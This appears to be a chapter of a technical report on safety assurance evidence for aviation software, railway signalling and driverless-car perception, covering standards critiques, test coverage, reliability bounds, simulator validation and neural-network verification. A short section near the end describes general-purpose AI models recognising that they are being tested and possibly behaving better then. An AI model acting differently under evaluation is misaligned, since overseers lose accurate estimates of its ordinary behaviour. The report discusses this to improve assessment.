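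Critics accept that the faults are hard to count but want evidence that the prescribed methods reduce risk. John McDermid, a safety researcher at the University of York, questioned whether risk varies with the integrity level, as the standards assume. He favoured evidence about the software itself over prescribed processes. If the more demanding levels do not produce safer software, developers may be spending money on documents when they could spend it on finding faults.

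In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway acknowledge that aviation software has a good safety record, but maintain that little is known about whether the standards "work", or even what that would mean. The record was achieved with the standards, backup equipment, trained pilots, experienced manufacturers and a separate safety assessment all in place. It gives some reason to keep that combination, but it does not show which of DO-178C's objectives contribute to safety.

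In one of the few direct studies of code, analysts examined the Level A and Level B software of the C-130J, a military transport aircraft. They used static analysis, which looks for errors without running the program. They found one anomaly in every 6 to 60 lines of C and one in every 250 lines of SPARK, a language designed for rigorous checking. They judged about 1% of the anomalies to have safety implications and found no significant difference between the two levels.

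These results are weak evidence against integrity levels. Daniels, who led one of the teams of analysts, recalls in *Thorough Test Suite?* (2019) that most of the code had not been through the full verification process of DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, so the results are a poor test of what the complete process achieves. Levels A and B also require much the same work, so comparing Level A with Level D would have been more informative. The difference between languages is larger, although different companies may have written the programs.

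Short (2019), in *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?*, estimated that railway signalling equipment built to SIL 4, the highest safety integrity level, had operated for 710 million hours without causing an accident. Short calculated the accident rate as if one accident had occurred, which gives 1.4 per billion hours. European railway standards associate SIL 4 with one to ten dangerous failures per billion hours.

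But most dangerous failures do not cause an accident. In Britain, about one accident occurred for every 500 times a train passed a red signal in circumstances that could have led to one. Short assumed a similar ratio for signalling, with 100 to 1,000 dangerous failures for each accident. That implies 100 to 1,000 dangerous failures per billion hours, which corresponds to SIL 2.

The estimate omits much equipment for which Short could not find figures. Including plausible guesses for some of it lowered the rate to about 10 per billion hours, the edge of the SIL 4 range. Short concluded that the data could not settle the matter. The data also cover only SIL 4 equipment, so even a complete count would not show that SIL 4 methods produce safer systems than SIL 2 methods.

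Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, argues against comparing standards for the most critical software by counting failures, because good development should leave almost none to count. He proposes treating compliance with a standard as grounds for confidence that the software contains no faults. If an assessor is justified in being 95% confident of this, the software has at least a 95% chance of never failing because of a fault, however long it operates. The 95% figure is hard to justify. Rushby proposed experiments to test the theory, but without data from such experiments the figure depends on expert judgement.

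Daniels and Tudor report that EASA will not accept development and quality assurance as the only protection against a shared error that could cause a total loss of flight controls. EASA has promoted separately developed programs, so that one mistake is less likely to disable them all. Daniels and Tudor doubt that this works as well as its supporters hope, because separate teams can make the same mistakes.

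Process evidence is most persuasive when a team uses established methods on a familiar kind of product, because the results of those methods are on record. Machine learning has no comparable record in aircraft controls. The safety of conventional aviation software is therefore weak evidence for the safety of a neural network developed by a different process, even if the network's documentation is equally thorough.

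### The unstated argument in DO-178C

Holloway and Graydon responded to the critics' demand for reasons by trying to reconstruct the safety argument that DO-178C leaves implicit. They used the standard's wording wherever possible and avoided guessing at its writers' reasons. A former FAA chief scientist for software reviewed several versions.

At Level D, the main argument is that the software does its job safely enough for its level because its high-level requirements correctly express what the aircraft system needs from it and the finished program meets those requirements. A separate "confidence argument" gives reasons to believe the evidence for both premises. It covers planning, the adequacy of the tests, configuration management, quality assurance and communication with the certification authority.

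Inferring safety from correctness is normally a mistake, because software can correctly follow a dangerous requirement. The inference holds under DO-178C only if a separate safety assessment has supplied adequate requirements and the right software level. For example, careful software development could not have corrected Boeing's misjudgement of the MCAS hazard.

Holloway and Graydon also found that DO-178C rarely explains why a set of objectives is enough. For example, Level D requires evidence that the high-level requirements are accurate, consistent and traceable to the system requirements. Level C also requires evidence that engineers can verify them, but the standard doesn't explain why Level D software doesn't need this evidence. Members of the committee that wrote the standard largely agreed on the objectives but often disagreed about the reasons for them, and even more about which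 levels each should apply to.

The argument also depends on the records being complete, but no objective requires developers to show directly that their requirements are complete. An assessor who checks only the listed objectives could therefore accept a well-documented project that lacks an important requirement. Holloway and Graydon suspect that some assessors ask for more than others partly because reasons are left unstated and demands for proof differ.

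The study concludes that the overall argument behind DO-178C seems reasonable in the abstract, but that its strength depends on the details of each project. The study does not show that following DO-178C makes software safe, but it makes the standard's assumptions easier to challenge. It also contributed to an FAA effort to base approval on a smaller set of general properties.

### What safety practitioners report

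Gleirscher and Nyokabi (2018), in *System Safety Practice*, surveyed 124 safety practitioners in 2017, mostly from aerospace and the car industry. The respondents most valued expert opinion, experience from earlier safety projects and accident reports as sources of knowledge for their decisions. Of seven possible problems, they most often rated inexperienced safety engineers and erroneous hazard analyses as having a high negative impact, and vague standards least often. These answers support paying close attention to competence, which DO-178C leaves to others.

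Of the roughly 80 respondents who gave an opinion, at least half also called existing methods and standards "not adequate" for applications based on AI or machine learning. This was the worst typical rating among the seven kinds of application in the survey. The survey predates AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800, so it does not show what practitioners think of this newer guidance.

Some respondents described how process evidence loses its value. One called safety work at two previous employers "a check box activity at best", and another complained that concern had shifted from assessing safety to showing compliance. About 36% said economic factors often strongly influenced how their organisations handled hazards, while 48% said this happened rarely or occasionally. Since the researchers recruited mainly through online groups and mailing lists, the percentages may not represent the profession. The answers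 are also opinions about what affects safety, and no one compared them with accident rates.

### What a safety management system audit can show

An auditor might check whether a driverless car company follows its own safety procedures by choosing 20 near-miss reports and tracing each one through the records. The auditor would look at whether an engineer assessed the near miss, updated the hazard log and corrected the problem, and whether anyone had the authority to delay a release.

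A sample with no mishandled reports offers limited reassurance. If the company mishandled 5% of its reports, a random sample of 20 would include none of them about 36% of the time. Finding that three of the 20 never reached the hazard log can be more informative, because it gives an assessor reason to doubt both the log and any claim that the company will find problems after release.

An audit can support the claim that a company will handle future versions of its product responsibly, which product tests cannot. For example, a manufacturer that retrains its pedestrian detector every month has no test results for next month's version. Before approving the car, the authority can check whether the company has tested its previous updates properly and whether it has ever withheld one that failed. An audit cannot establish how often the car misses pedestrians, because how well a company is run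 does not determine how well its detector works.

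## Test results and simulation

A manufacturer has to test a car to find out how often it fails to detect pedestrians. A test report records what a system did with particular inputs. It supports a claim about other inputs only if there is reason to expect the system to respond to them similarly.

### Tests against requirements

For each software requirement, aircraft engineers need tests with normal inputs and "robustness" tests with abnormal ones, such as a sensor reading outside its possible range. They then check that every requirement has a test.

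Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) explain in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* why testing software against its requirements is not enough. The requirements may omit some of what the code does, or describe it too broadly for the tests to reach every behaviour. Engineers therefore measure structural coverage, the share of the code's structure that the tests exercise.

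The tests still have to come from the requirements. An engineer who writes them from the code tends to treat whatever the code does as correct, and cannot discover a requirement the programmer forgot.

### Coverage with three conditions

Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which means showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program opens the thrust reversers only if the pilot has pulled the lever and there is weight on the left or right wheels. These three conditions have eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC.

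| Test | Lever pulled | Weight on left wheels | Weight on right wheels | Reversers open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the lever, tests 1 and 3 only in the left wheels, and tests 3 and 4 only in the right wheels. The outcome changes in each pair. Statement coverage would need only test 1. Decision coverage would need only tests 1 and 3, which would not show whether the lever or the right wheels had any effect.

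If the programmer had mistakenly required weight on both sides, the four tests would catch the mistake, because the reversers would stay closed in test 1. If the programmer had instead written "left or right, but not both", the program would pass all four tests with full MC/DC, but the reversers would stay closed after every normal landing, when the aircraft has weight on both sets of wheels. A test of a normal landing, which any engineer working from the requirements should include, would expose this mistake.

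A decision with n conditions generally needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, compared with 2ⁿ to test every combination. With 36 conditions, the minimum is 37 tests, while testing every combination would take about 69 billion, or 22 years at 100 tests a second. Decisions with that many conditions are rare. Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce a count of about 20,000 logical expressions in Level A software from five aircraft units, of which about 81% had a single condition and only two had 36 or more.

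### Why code coverage reveals little about a neural network

In conventional code, an untested branch is a specific place where a fault may remain. A neural network has few such branches, so researchers have tried to measure coverage of its neurons instead. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test input activates. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) describes it as the counterpart of statement coverage. Finer versions divide each neuron's range of outputs into sections and count the sections that the tests reach. A version of MC/DC checks whether a change in one neuron changes another in the next layer.

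Neuron coverage is too easy to achieve. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs achieved nearly 100% coverage, and reports further unusual behaviour after coverage reached 100%.

The finer measures do not seem to help much. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) tested seven coverage measures in 210 combinations of measure, network, dataset and test-set size, and concluded that they were not good indicators of how many faults a test set finds. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) examined the MC/DC version on 200 test sets of 1,000 images each. Some images were adversarial, meaning slightly altered to make the network fail. The correlation between coverage and the share of adversarial images was −0.54, so sets with higher coverage tended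 to contain fewer of them.

That experiment used one network and one method of altering images, and adversarial images may differ from the failures that occur on the road. An assessor still has little reason to give neuron coverage much weight. Some proposed measures cannot show when testing is complete. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) concludes that one of them, NLC, is not a coverage measure. Its values have no upper limit, so no result could count as full coverage.

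### Held-out test sets

The usual evidence for a learned component is its error rate on a held-out test set, a set of examples the developers did not use for training or design decisions. For a program that reads X-rays, these would be stored X-rays with known diagnoses. The error rate measures only how the program performs alone, and only a study with radiologists could show how they perform with its help.

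A large test set can contain less information than its size suggests. Suppose a manufacturer has 10,000 images of pedestrians, and its detector misses 6% of them. If the images were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 5.5% to 6.5%, within a 7% limit. But suppose they come from 100 drives, with 100 images from each. Images from the same drive share a street, a camera and the weather, so the detector's errors tend to occur together.

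Statisticians allow for the correlation between results from the same drive by dividing the number of images by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of images per drive and r is the correlation. With 100 images per drive and an r of 0.1, the divisor is 10.9, so the 10,000 images provide about as much information as 917 independent ones. The interval widens to about 4.5% to 7.5%, and the manufacturer can no longer be confident that the detector meets the limit. Collecting images from more drives would narrow the interval much more than collecting more images from each drive.

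The developers also need to separate the data by drive. If they assign images to the training and test sets at random, neighbouring frames of the same pedestrian can end up in both. The detector may then score well on the test partly because it was trained on almost the same images.

### Robustness tests

A robustness test for a learned component measures how its performance changes as conditions get worse. Engineers might take a detector's held-out test images, add artificial fog in ten steps and record the miss rate at each. If the miss rate first exceeds the 7% limit at the sixth step, they have evidence about where to set the boundary of the operational design domain. The strength of that evidence depends on how closely the artificial fog matches real fog. It may reduce contrast realistically but omit the water droplets that collect on a lens.

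Engineers can also search for the smallest change to an input that makes the detector fail. This can reveal a weakness that random tests would almost never find. It does not show how often the failure would occur, because the search targets unusual inputs.

When conditions change after release, developers may have thousands of new images but time to label only a few hundred. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) compared methods for choosing which examples to label. Methods that favoured varied inputs estimated a network's accuracy better than methods designed for that task. A developer who reports accuracy from a selected sample should therefore explain how they chose it.

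### Scenario tests and coverage of the operational design domain

A car can stop too late even if its detector recognises the pedestrian in every image, so scenario tests examine the whole driving system in a described situation, such as a child running out from behind a van. Their value depends partly on how much of the operational design domain they cover. As *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out, nobody can list every conceivable driving situation, so developers divide the domain into a manageable number of categories and count how many they have tested.

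*WM-Cov* (2026) gives a formula for this. For each feature, such as the type of interaction between road users or the level of risk, developers calculate the share of categories that appear in at least one test. They also calculate the share of pairs of categories that appear together. The final score is:

coverage = α × (weighted average for single features) + (1 − α) × (coverage of pairs)

The developers choose α, a number between 0 and 1. The formula includes pairs because driving failures often arise from an interaction between the setting and someone's behaviour.

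Consider three features with three categories each: weather (clear, rain or fog), light (day, dusk or night) and the pedestrian's movement (standing, walking or running). There are 27 combinations of all three features, and also 27 possible pairs. A developer runs three tests:

- a standing pedestrian on a clear day
- a walking pedestrian in rain at dusk
- a running pedestrian in fog at night.

Every category appears once, so coverage of single features is 100%. Each test contains three pairs, so the tests cover nine of the 27 possible pairs, or 33%. The combined score is 67% with α set to 0.5 and 87% with α set to 0.8. The developer can raise the combined score by increasing α, without running another test, so an assessor needs to see the separate figures.

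Nine well-chosen tests would cover all 27 pairs and score 100% whatever the value of α. They would still omit 18 of the 27 full combinations, possibly including a pedestrian running through fog at dusk. SMIRK's 25 simulated drives likewise included every pair of conditions but only about 1% of the 2,430 possible scenarios.

The categories are also a matter of judgement. "Rain" could mean drizzle or a cloudburst, and missing a feature that nobody thought to list, such as reflective clothing, does not lower the coverage figure. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites earlier work that found no systematic way to decide what coverage is meaningful when developers choose test values by category or combination. A coverage figure is most useful for finding gaps in testing within the domain as the developer has described it.

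Failure counts can also mislead when they include duplicates. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a set of 52 failure scenarios, of which only four were distinct. The other 48 differed from those four only in objects that were irrelevant to how the car should drive. A reader who didn't check for duplicates might think the testers had found more than 50 weaknesses, or that fixing four faults was an impressive improvement.

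### Whether test results predict performance in use

Developers often test a driving system on recorded journeys because these tests are quick and repeatable. In such "open-loop" tests, the system proposes actions, but they don't affect what happens next. In a "closed-loop" test, the system drives, usually in a simulator, so a small steering error can put it in a situation that the recorded driver never met. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives this as one reason the two kinds of test give different results. Another is that open-loop tests often penalise a safe manoeuvre just because the recorded driver chose a different one.

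*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared published results for eight driving systems on one open-loop and one closed-loop benchmark. The overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.90, although some systems ranked differently on the two. The open-loop collision score had a correlation of only 0.45 with the closed-loop score, which could easily be chance with eight systems. Open-loop tests may therefore be reasonable for choosing which systems to develop further, but their collision scores are weak evidence of how well those systems will drive. The closed-loop benchmark is a simulation, so the comparison does not show whether either score predicts crashes on roads.

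Automatic emergency braking allows a better check of test results, because many cars on the road already have it. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) used to test whether cars braked for a stationary car at 12 and 25 mph. It dropped this low-speed test in 2022, after nearly every car had earned the top rating, according to *More Vehicles Safer with Collision Mitigation at Higher Speeds* (2025). Yet MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* estimates that emergency braking prevented only 52% of the relevant crashes in cars from model years 2021 to 2023.

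The replacement test uses speeds of 31 to 43 mph and adds a motorcycle and a lorry trailer as obstacles. IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* (2025) reports that 22 of the latest 30 vehicles earned one of the top two ratings, compared with three of the first ten small SUVs about ten months earlier. Manufacturers may have improved their systems' ability to avoid crashes in general, or mainly their performance on this test. Crash records will eventually help show which.

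Tests in one part of the domain may also reveal little about another. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022) found that cars with pedestrian braking had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes than cars without it, but found no difference on unlit roads at night. The developer of a system like SMIRK, whose domain includes only daylight, could not use its test results to support a claim about driving after dark. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) likewise notes that performance has improved in standard tests but problems may remain in low light.

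### What testing without failures can show

Even if every test is realistic, a run of successes puts only a limited bound on the failure rate. Suppose each trial has the same probability p of failure and the trials are independent. The probability that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

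p ≈ 3/n

If a car stops for 300 pedestrians in 300 independent trials, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, the manufacturer would need 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure would raise that number to about 47,000. Drug safety specialists apply the same rule to a side effect that no patient in a trial has had, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

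For a system that runs continuously, the bound is 3 divided by the number of hours. Showing that catastrophic failures occur less than once in a billion flight hours would therefore take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 342,000 years. With 1,000 aircraft in the air day and night, it would take about 342 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, which is ten times stricter than one failure in a billion hours. Even with 10,000 copies of a system that just met the target, testing would take 114 years on average to produce the first failure. Tests that ran faster than real time could finish much sooner. For example, if a program receives one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, a single copy would need only 1.3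 years. But a flight control program receives ten or more inputs a second, so its tests can't run much faster than real time.

Finding and correcting faults during testing improves reliability more and more slowly, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives data from a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time increased about twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure increased less than fourfold.

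Littlewood and Strigini also used Bayesian statistics, which combine test results with what an assessor believed beforehand. For an assessor with no prior knowledge, a system that has run for T hours without failing has a probability of T/(T + t) of running for another t hours. It therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours after 1,000 hours without failure, and another billion only after a billion. An assessor can reach that level of confidence after a short test only if they were almost that confident before it.

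### Assumptions behind the bound

The calculation depends on four assumptions:

- The tests contain the same mix of situations as real use.
- The trials are independent.
- The failure rate stays constant, so neither the system nor its surroundings change.
- Someone notices every failure.

A manufacturer that retrains its detector every month breaks the third assumption and, strictly speaking, has to start counting again with each version. It can carry over earlier results only with separate evidence that the update did no harm. A mistake in the program that decides whether each test has passed can break the fourth assumption. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) recommends additional evidence to rule out such explanations for a perfect record.

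Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examined the assumption that tests of a nuclear protection system are statistically independent. They found that taking this for granted can make an assessment "extremely optimistic", because software with a high failure rate can still be very likely to pass a long series of related tests. Their method lets assessors include their doubts about independence in the calculation. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate the lowest probability of future failure-free operation that is consistent with a range of prior beliefs. Such methods make claims more cautious but do not reduce the testing needed for a billion-hour claim.

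Standards differ on the use of statistical evidence for software reliability. Daniels and Tudor report that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its top integrity level, while noting that very low failure rates are hard to demonstrate. DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development measures such as the rate of finding defects, on the grounds that the available methods did not produce trustworthy results.

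The bound is practical for less demanding claims. Showing that a nuclear shutdown system fails at most once in 1,000 demands takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. Driverless cars fall between the two cases. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024) discusses an example criterion of one death in ten million hours of operation. Showing this directly would take 30 million hours without a death, or about eight years for 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day. The same limit applies to miles driven on public roads, so developers look for ways to do most of their testing elsewhere.

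### How simulation widens testing

If 10,000 computers each simulated an aircraft at 100 times real speed, they could complete three billion flight hours in about four months, but the resulting bound on the failure rate would apply only to the simulated aircraft. If the real aircraft fails once in a million hours for a reason that the simulator omits, the simulation will not reveal that failure, however long it runs.

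Simulation is useful for choosing difficult situations and varying them. Engineers can rerun a near-collision, slightly changing the pedestrian's speed, the wetness of the road or the position of a parked van, to find out where the car starts to fail. They can then check the most informative cases on a track. UN Regulation No. 185 requires manufacturers to combine simulation with track and road tests.

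A simulation can include real components. In software-in-the-loop testing, the driving software runs in an entirely simulated world. Hardware-in-the-loop testing adds the computer that will control the car, which can reveal timing problems. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a real car moves on a track while its software receives simulated sensor data. In mixed reality, engineers insert virtual objects into the data from real sensors. Adding real components makes some results more realistic but makes testing much slower.

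### Validating a simulator

Engineers first verify the simulator by checking that its program solves the equations correctly. They then adjust it to match measurements from the real system, and validate it against measurements they did not use for the adjustment. Without separate data, a good match might show only that the simulator fits the few examples used to adjust it.

Suppose engineers measure braking on a dry track at 30, 50 and 70 km/h, and the simulated stopping distances are always within 5% of the real ones. At 70 km/h the car stops in about 24 metres, so the error could be up to 1.2 metres. A simulated stop half a metre from a pedestrian is therefore not good evidence that the real car would avoid a collision. A simulated stop three metres away is much better evidence, provided the road is dry and the speed is between 30 and 70 km/h. Wet roads are outside the simulator's range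 of validity until the engineers have tested it on them.

A simulation's average error can hide serious errors in particular manoeuvres. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, gave identical steering commands to a small-scale car and a simulation of it. The simulated car's turning radius was too small by 14% on right turns and 45% on left turns. They suspected that the simulation had been calibrated on right turns and that the real car steered differently to the left.

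### Driving, flight and medical devices

The three industries validate simulators in similar ways but differ in who decides how accurate they must be.

| | Driving | Flight | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical use | Rare and dangerous traffic situations | Training pilots and studying their responses | Stress in an implant, or blood sugar in virtual patients |
| Reference data | Track tests and recorded drives | Flight tests | Laboratory, animal or patient data |
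| Error bounds | The manufacturer justifies them | The regulator sets them for standard manoeuvres | The manufacturer justifies them according to the risk |
| Range of validity | The conditions that validation covered | Speeds and angles supported by flight or wind tunnel data | The stated "context of use" |

Aviation has the most specific rules, at least for simulators that train pilots. Under US federal rules, a simulated normal take-off must stay within 3 knots of the airspeed measured in flight, 1.5 degrees of the pitch angle and 20 feet of the height. For training in stalls and other upsets, the rules separate flight conditions supported by flight tests from those based on wind tunnel data or extrapolation, so an instructor can tell when the simulated aircraft's behaviour becomes less certain.

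An accurate flight simulator can still give a misleading result if the test omits relevant conditions. Boeing's MCAS tests, for example, omitted the warnings that a faulty sensor would also trigger. Matching flight data more closely would not have corrected that omission.

Under the FDA's 2023 guidance on physics-based models for medical devices, manufacturers should state the question the model will help answer and the role its results will play. A model needs stronger validation if a wrong answer could seriously harm a patient and little other evidence is available. For example, a manufacturer might simulate ten sizes of a heart stent to find the one most likely to crack, then test that size in the laboratory. To omit the laboratory test, the manufacturer would need much better evidence that the model is accurate.

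Simulation can also replace some early medical tests. In 2008 the FDA accepted a diabetes simulator with 300 virtual patients as a substitute for animal tests of programs that control insulin pumps. The programs still needed human trials, because the simulator might not reproduce how people exercise, fall ill and forget meals.

There is much less agreement on numbers for driving, partly because a simulator must represent other road users as well as the car. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the European Commission proposed in April 2026 to clarify that assessors could use virtual tests to confirm a manufacturer's results if the tests were within the "scope and capability" of the simulation tools. A UN workshop later that year discussed letting virtual tests replace physical ones in other vehicle regulations. GlobalAutoRegs lists credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins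 among the unresolved issues.

The Dutch vehicle authority assesses simulation tools as a separate step when approving new driver-assistance systems. *ADAS L2 developments* (Gouweleeuw and Mostert, 2026), written by two of the authority's staff, describes this step alongside track tests, road tests and an audit of the company. It adds that end-to-end driving models do not fit traditional testing well, partly because their tests are hard to repeat exactly.

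### How far simulated and real results differ

A simulator can cause false confidence by missing failures that occur in reality, or false alarms by showing failures that would not occur. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco found both problems when they tested two driving systems on indoor tracks with their small-scale car. One was an end-to-end neural network that steered from camera images. The other was a modular system that located obstacles with a laser-type depth sensor and then planned a path. They counted hitting an obstacle or leaving the lane as a failure.

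| Driving system and scenario | Real car | Full simulation | Real car with simulated sensor data | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, obstacle on a bend | 0 of 5 failed | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, obstacle on a bend | 4 of 8 failed | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 failed | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |

The first two rows come from the same track. In an easier scenario there, with obstacles only on the straights, neither system failed in any type of test. A developer who had validated the simulator only in that scenario would have found that its failure results matched those of the physical tests perfectly.

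The team then repeated the scenario with an obstacle on the bend, but gave the modular system the true positions of the obstacles. The system completed all eight real runs and all eight simulated ones, so the earlier failures must have come from its obstacle detection. The simulated depth data had been too clean to reveal the problem. This also explains why putting a real car into the test helped less than using real sensor data.

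The experiment had few runs. Eight simulated runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%, by the exact calculation that the 3/n rule approximates. The difference between four failures in eight and none in eight could conceivably be chance, but the complete reversal for the end-to-end system is much harder to explain that way. A model car in a room also leaves out most of what makes public roads difficult. The experiment is good evidence that a simulator can either understate or overstate failure rates, but its percentages do not carry over to full-size cars.

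Research on this gap seldom measures its effect on safety. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies, of which 76% tried to reduce the gap. Only 61 reported more than one of four types of measurement: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle movement and safety outcomes. A study that makes simulated images more realistic may therefore not show whether the car would still pass and fail the same tests.

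*In the Driver's Seat* (2026) reports that engineers at several companies said a simulator could be good enough for testing how a car plans its route but unsuitable for testing its sensors. One engineer added that a neural network may behave differently after it is converted to run on the car's computer. The safety case should therefore identify which version of the network each simulation tested, and include some tests of the converted network.

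### Models that recognise a test

All of these methods assume that a system behaves the same in a test as it would in identical circumstances outside the test. Volkswagen deliberately broke this assumption by programming diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and reduce their pollution only during them. A pedestrian detector like SMIRK's has no comparable mechanism for detecting a test.

A general-purpose AI model may detect signs that it is being tested, such as an artificial scenario or an unusually convenient opportunity to misbehave, without anyone programming it to. Some models have produced text during tests saying that they seemed to be under evaluation.

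If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, running more tests of the same kind will make the estimate of its ordinary behaviour more precise but not more accurate. Developers can make the tests more realistic, or compare the results with samples of the model's behaviour in ordinary use. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so the lack of any mention is only weak evidence that it didn't recognise the test.

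## Mathematical proofs and studies of a model's internals

A system may pass many tests and still fail on an input that nobody tried. The faulty thrust reverser program passed four tests that achieved full MC/DC, yet it would have kept the reversers closed after every normal landing. A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, as long as its assumptions hold. Formal methods are techniques for producing such proofs.

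### Three ways to prove something about software

| Method | What it takes in | What it guarantees | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | The program's code, without running it | If the tool is sound, no input can cause the kinds of error it looks for, such as division by zero | A list of warnings, with the engineers' reasons for dismissing any false ones |
| Model checking | A model of the system's possible states and a property to check | The property holds in every state the model can reach | Confirmation, or a sequence of steps that breaks the property |
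| Theorem proving | A program or design, a specification and a proof | The program meets the specification for all inputs | A proof that a small checking program can run again |

A method is sound if every property it reports as true is true. Many static analysers are useful for finding errors but are not sound, so a clean report from one does not rule errors out.

For the reverser program, a model checker would try all eight combinations of lever and wheels and report the one that fails, which has weight on both sets of wheels. Larger systems can have too many states to search. Theorem proving replaces the search with a general argument, but someone has to find it. The argument often depends on "loop invariants", facts that stay true each time a program repeats a series of steps.

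According to *Software is infrastructure* (2025), Airbus replaced unit tests, which check one small part of a program at a time, with "unit proof" for safety-critical code, starting with the A400M, A380 and A350. Collins Aerospace and Rolls-Royce have instead used model checkers to generate test cases. At Collins, this can save hundreds of person-days on a large system. The resulting tests fit easily into the usual certification process, but they provide only as much assurance as testing can.

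Aviation authorities can credit proofs under DO-333, a 2011 supplement to DO-178C. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes how DO-333 adds to, modifies or replaces DO-178C's objectives when developers use formal methods. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) notes that DO-333 emphasises sound methods. A proof can replace some tests, but the developer has to justify the method, state its assumptions and still run tests on the aircraft's own computer. The developer also has to link a proof about source code to the compiled program, because a compiler can introduce errors.

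### Proving a property of a neural network

To verify a neural network, engineers state a property of the whole network, for example that its output stays within certain limits for every input in a given range. A verification tool then proves the property, finds an input that breaks it (a counterexample) or runs out of time.

The simplest method is to work out the range of values each part of the network can produce. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of a tiny network with one input, x, and two hidden units. The first unit computes max(0, x), the second max(0, −x), and the output is their sum. Engineers might want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1.

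| Range of x | First unit | Second unit | Calculated range of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |

The first row is inconclusive because the calculated maximum of 2 is above the limit. The calculation overestimates the maximum because it treats the units as independent, although they can never both be 1 for the same x. Splitting the range at zero removes this error and gives a maximum of 1 in each half, which proves the property. If the limit had been 0.8, the tool could have disproved the property by trying x = 0.9, which gives an output of 0.9.

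Splitting can take a very long time. Each unit of this kind is either active or inactive, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Practical tools calculate tighter ranges than those in this example and split only where they need to.

### The ACAS Xu study

ACAS Xu is a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. An early version looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about whether certified aircraft computers had enough memory. Researchers replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that needed less than 3 megabytes. Each network uses the positions, directions and speeds of two aircraft to choose between continuing as before and making a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

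Developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still give bad advice in situations between the simulated ones. Katz and colleagues therefore wrote ten properties, including that the networks never advise continuing when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. They proved most of them on the networks they checked. An 11-hour search found a counterexample, in which a network's advice differed from the table's. Simulations had already shown signs of this error, and the researchers expected retraining to correct it.

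Another property failed on 35 networks, but the researchers judged the networks' behaviour acceptable. The tool had worked correctly, but the property did not express what people wanted because it did not account for the networks' tendency to repeat their previous advice.

More seriously, the properties covered only single pieces of advice, but whether two aircraft collide depends on how they move as the system updates its advice every second. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) modelled this movement, assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed advice immediately and an intruder that flew straight. Even so, Bak and Tran usually needed less than a minute to find an encounter in which the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other at the same altitude. In one, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system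 turned it back.

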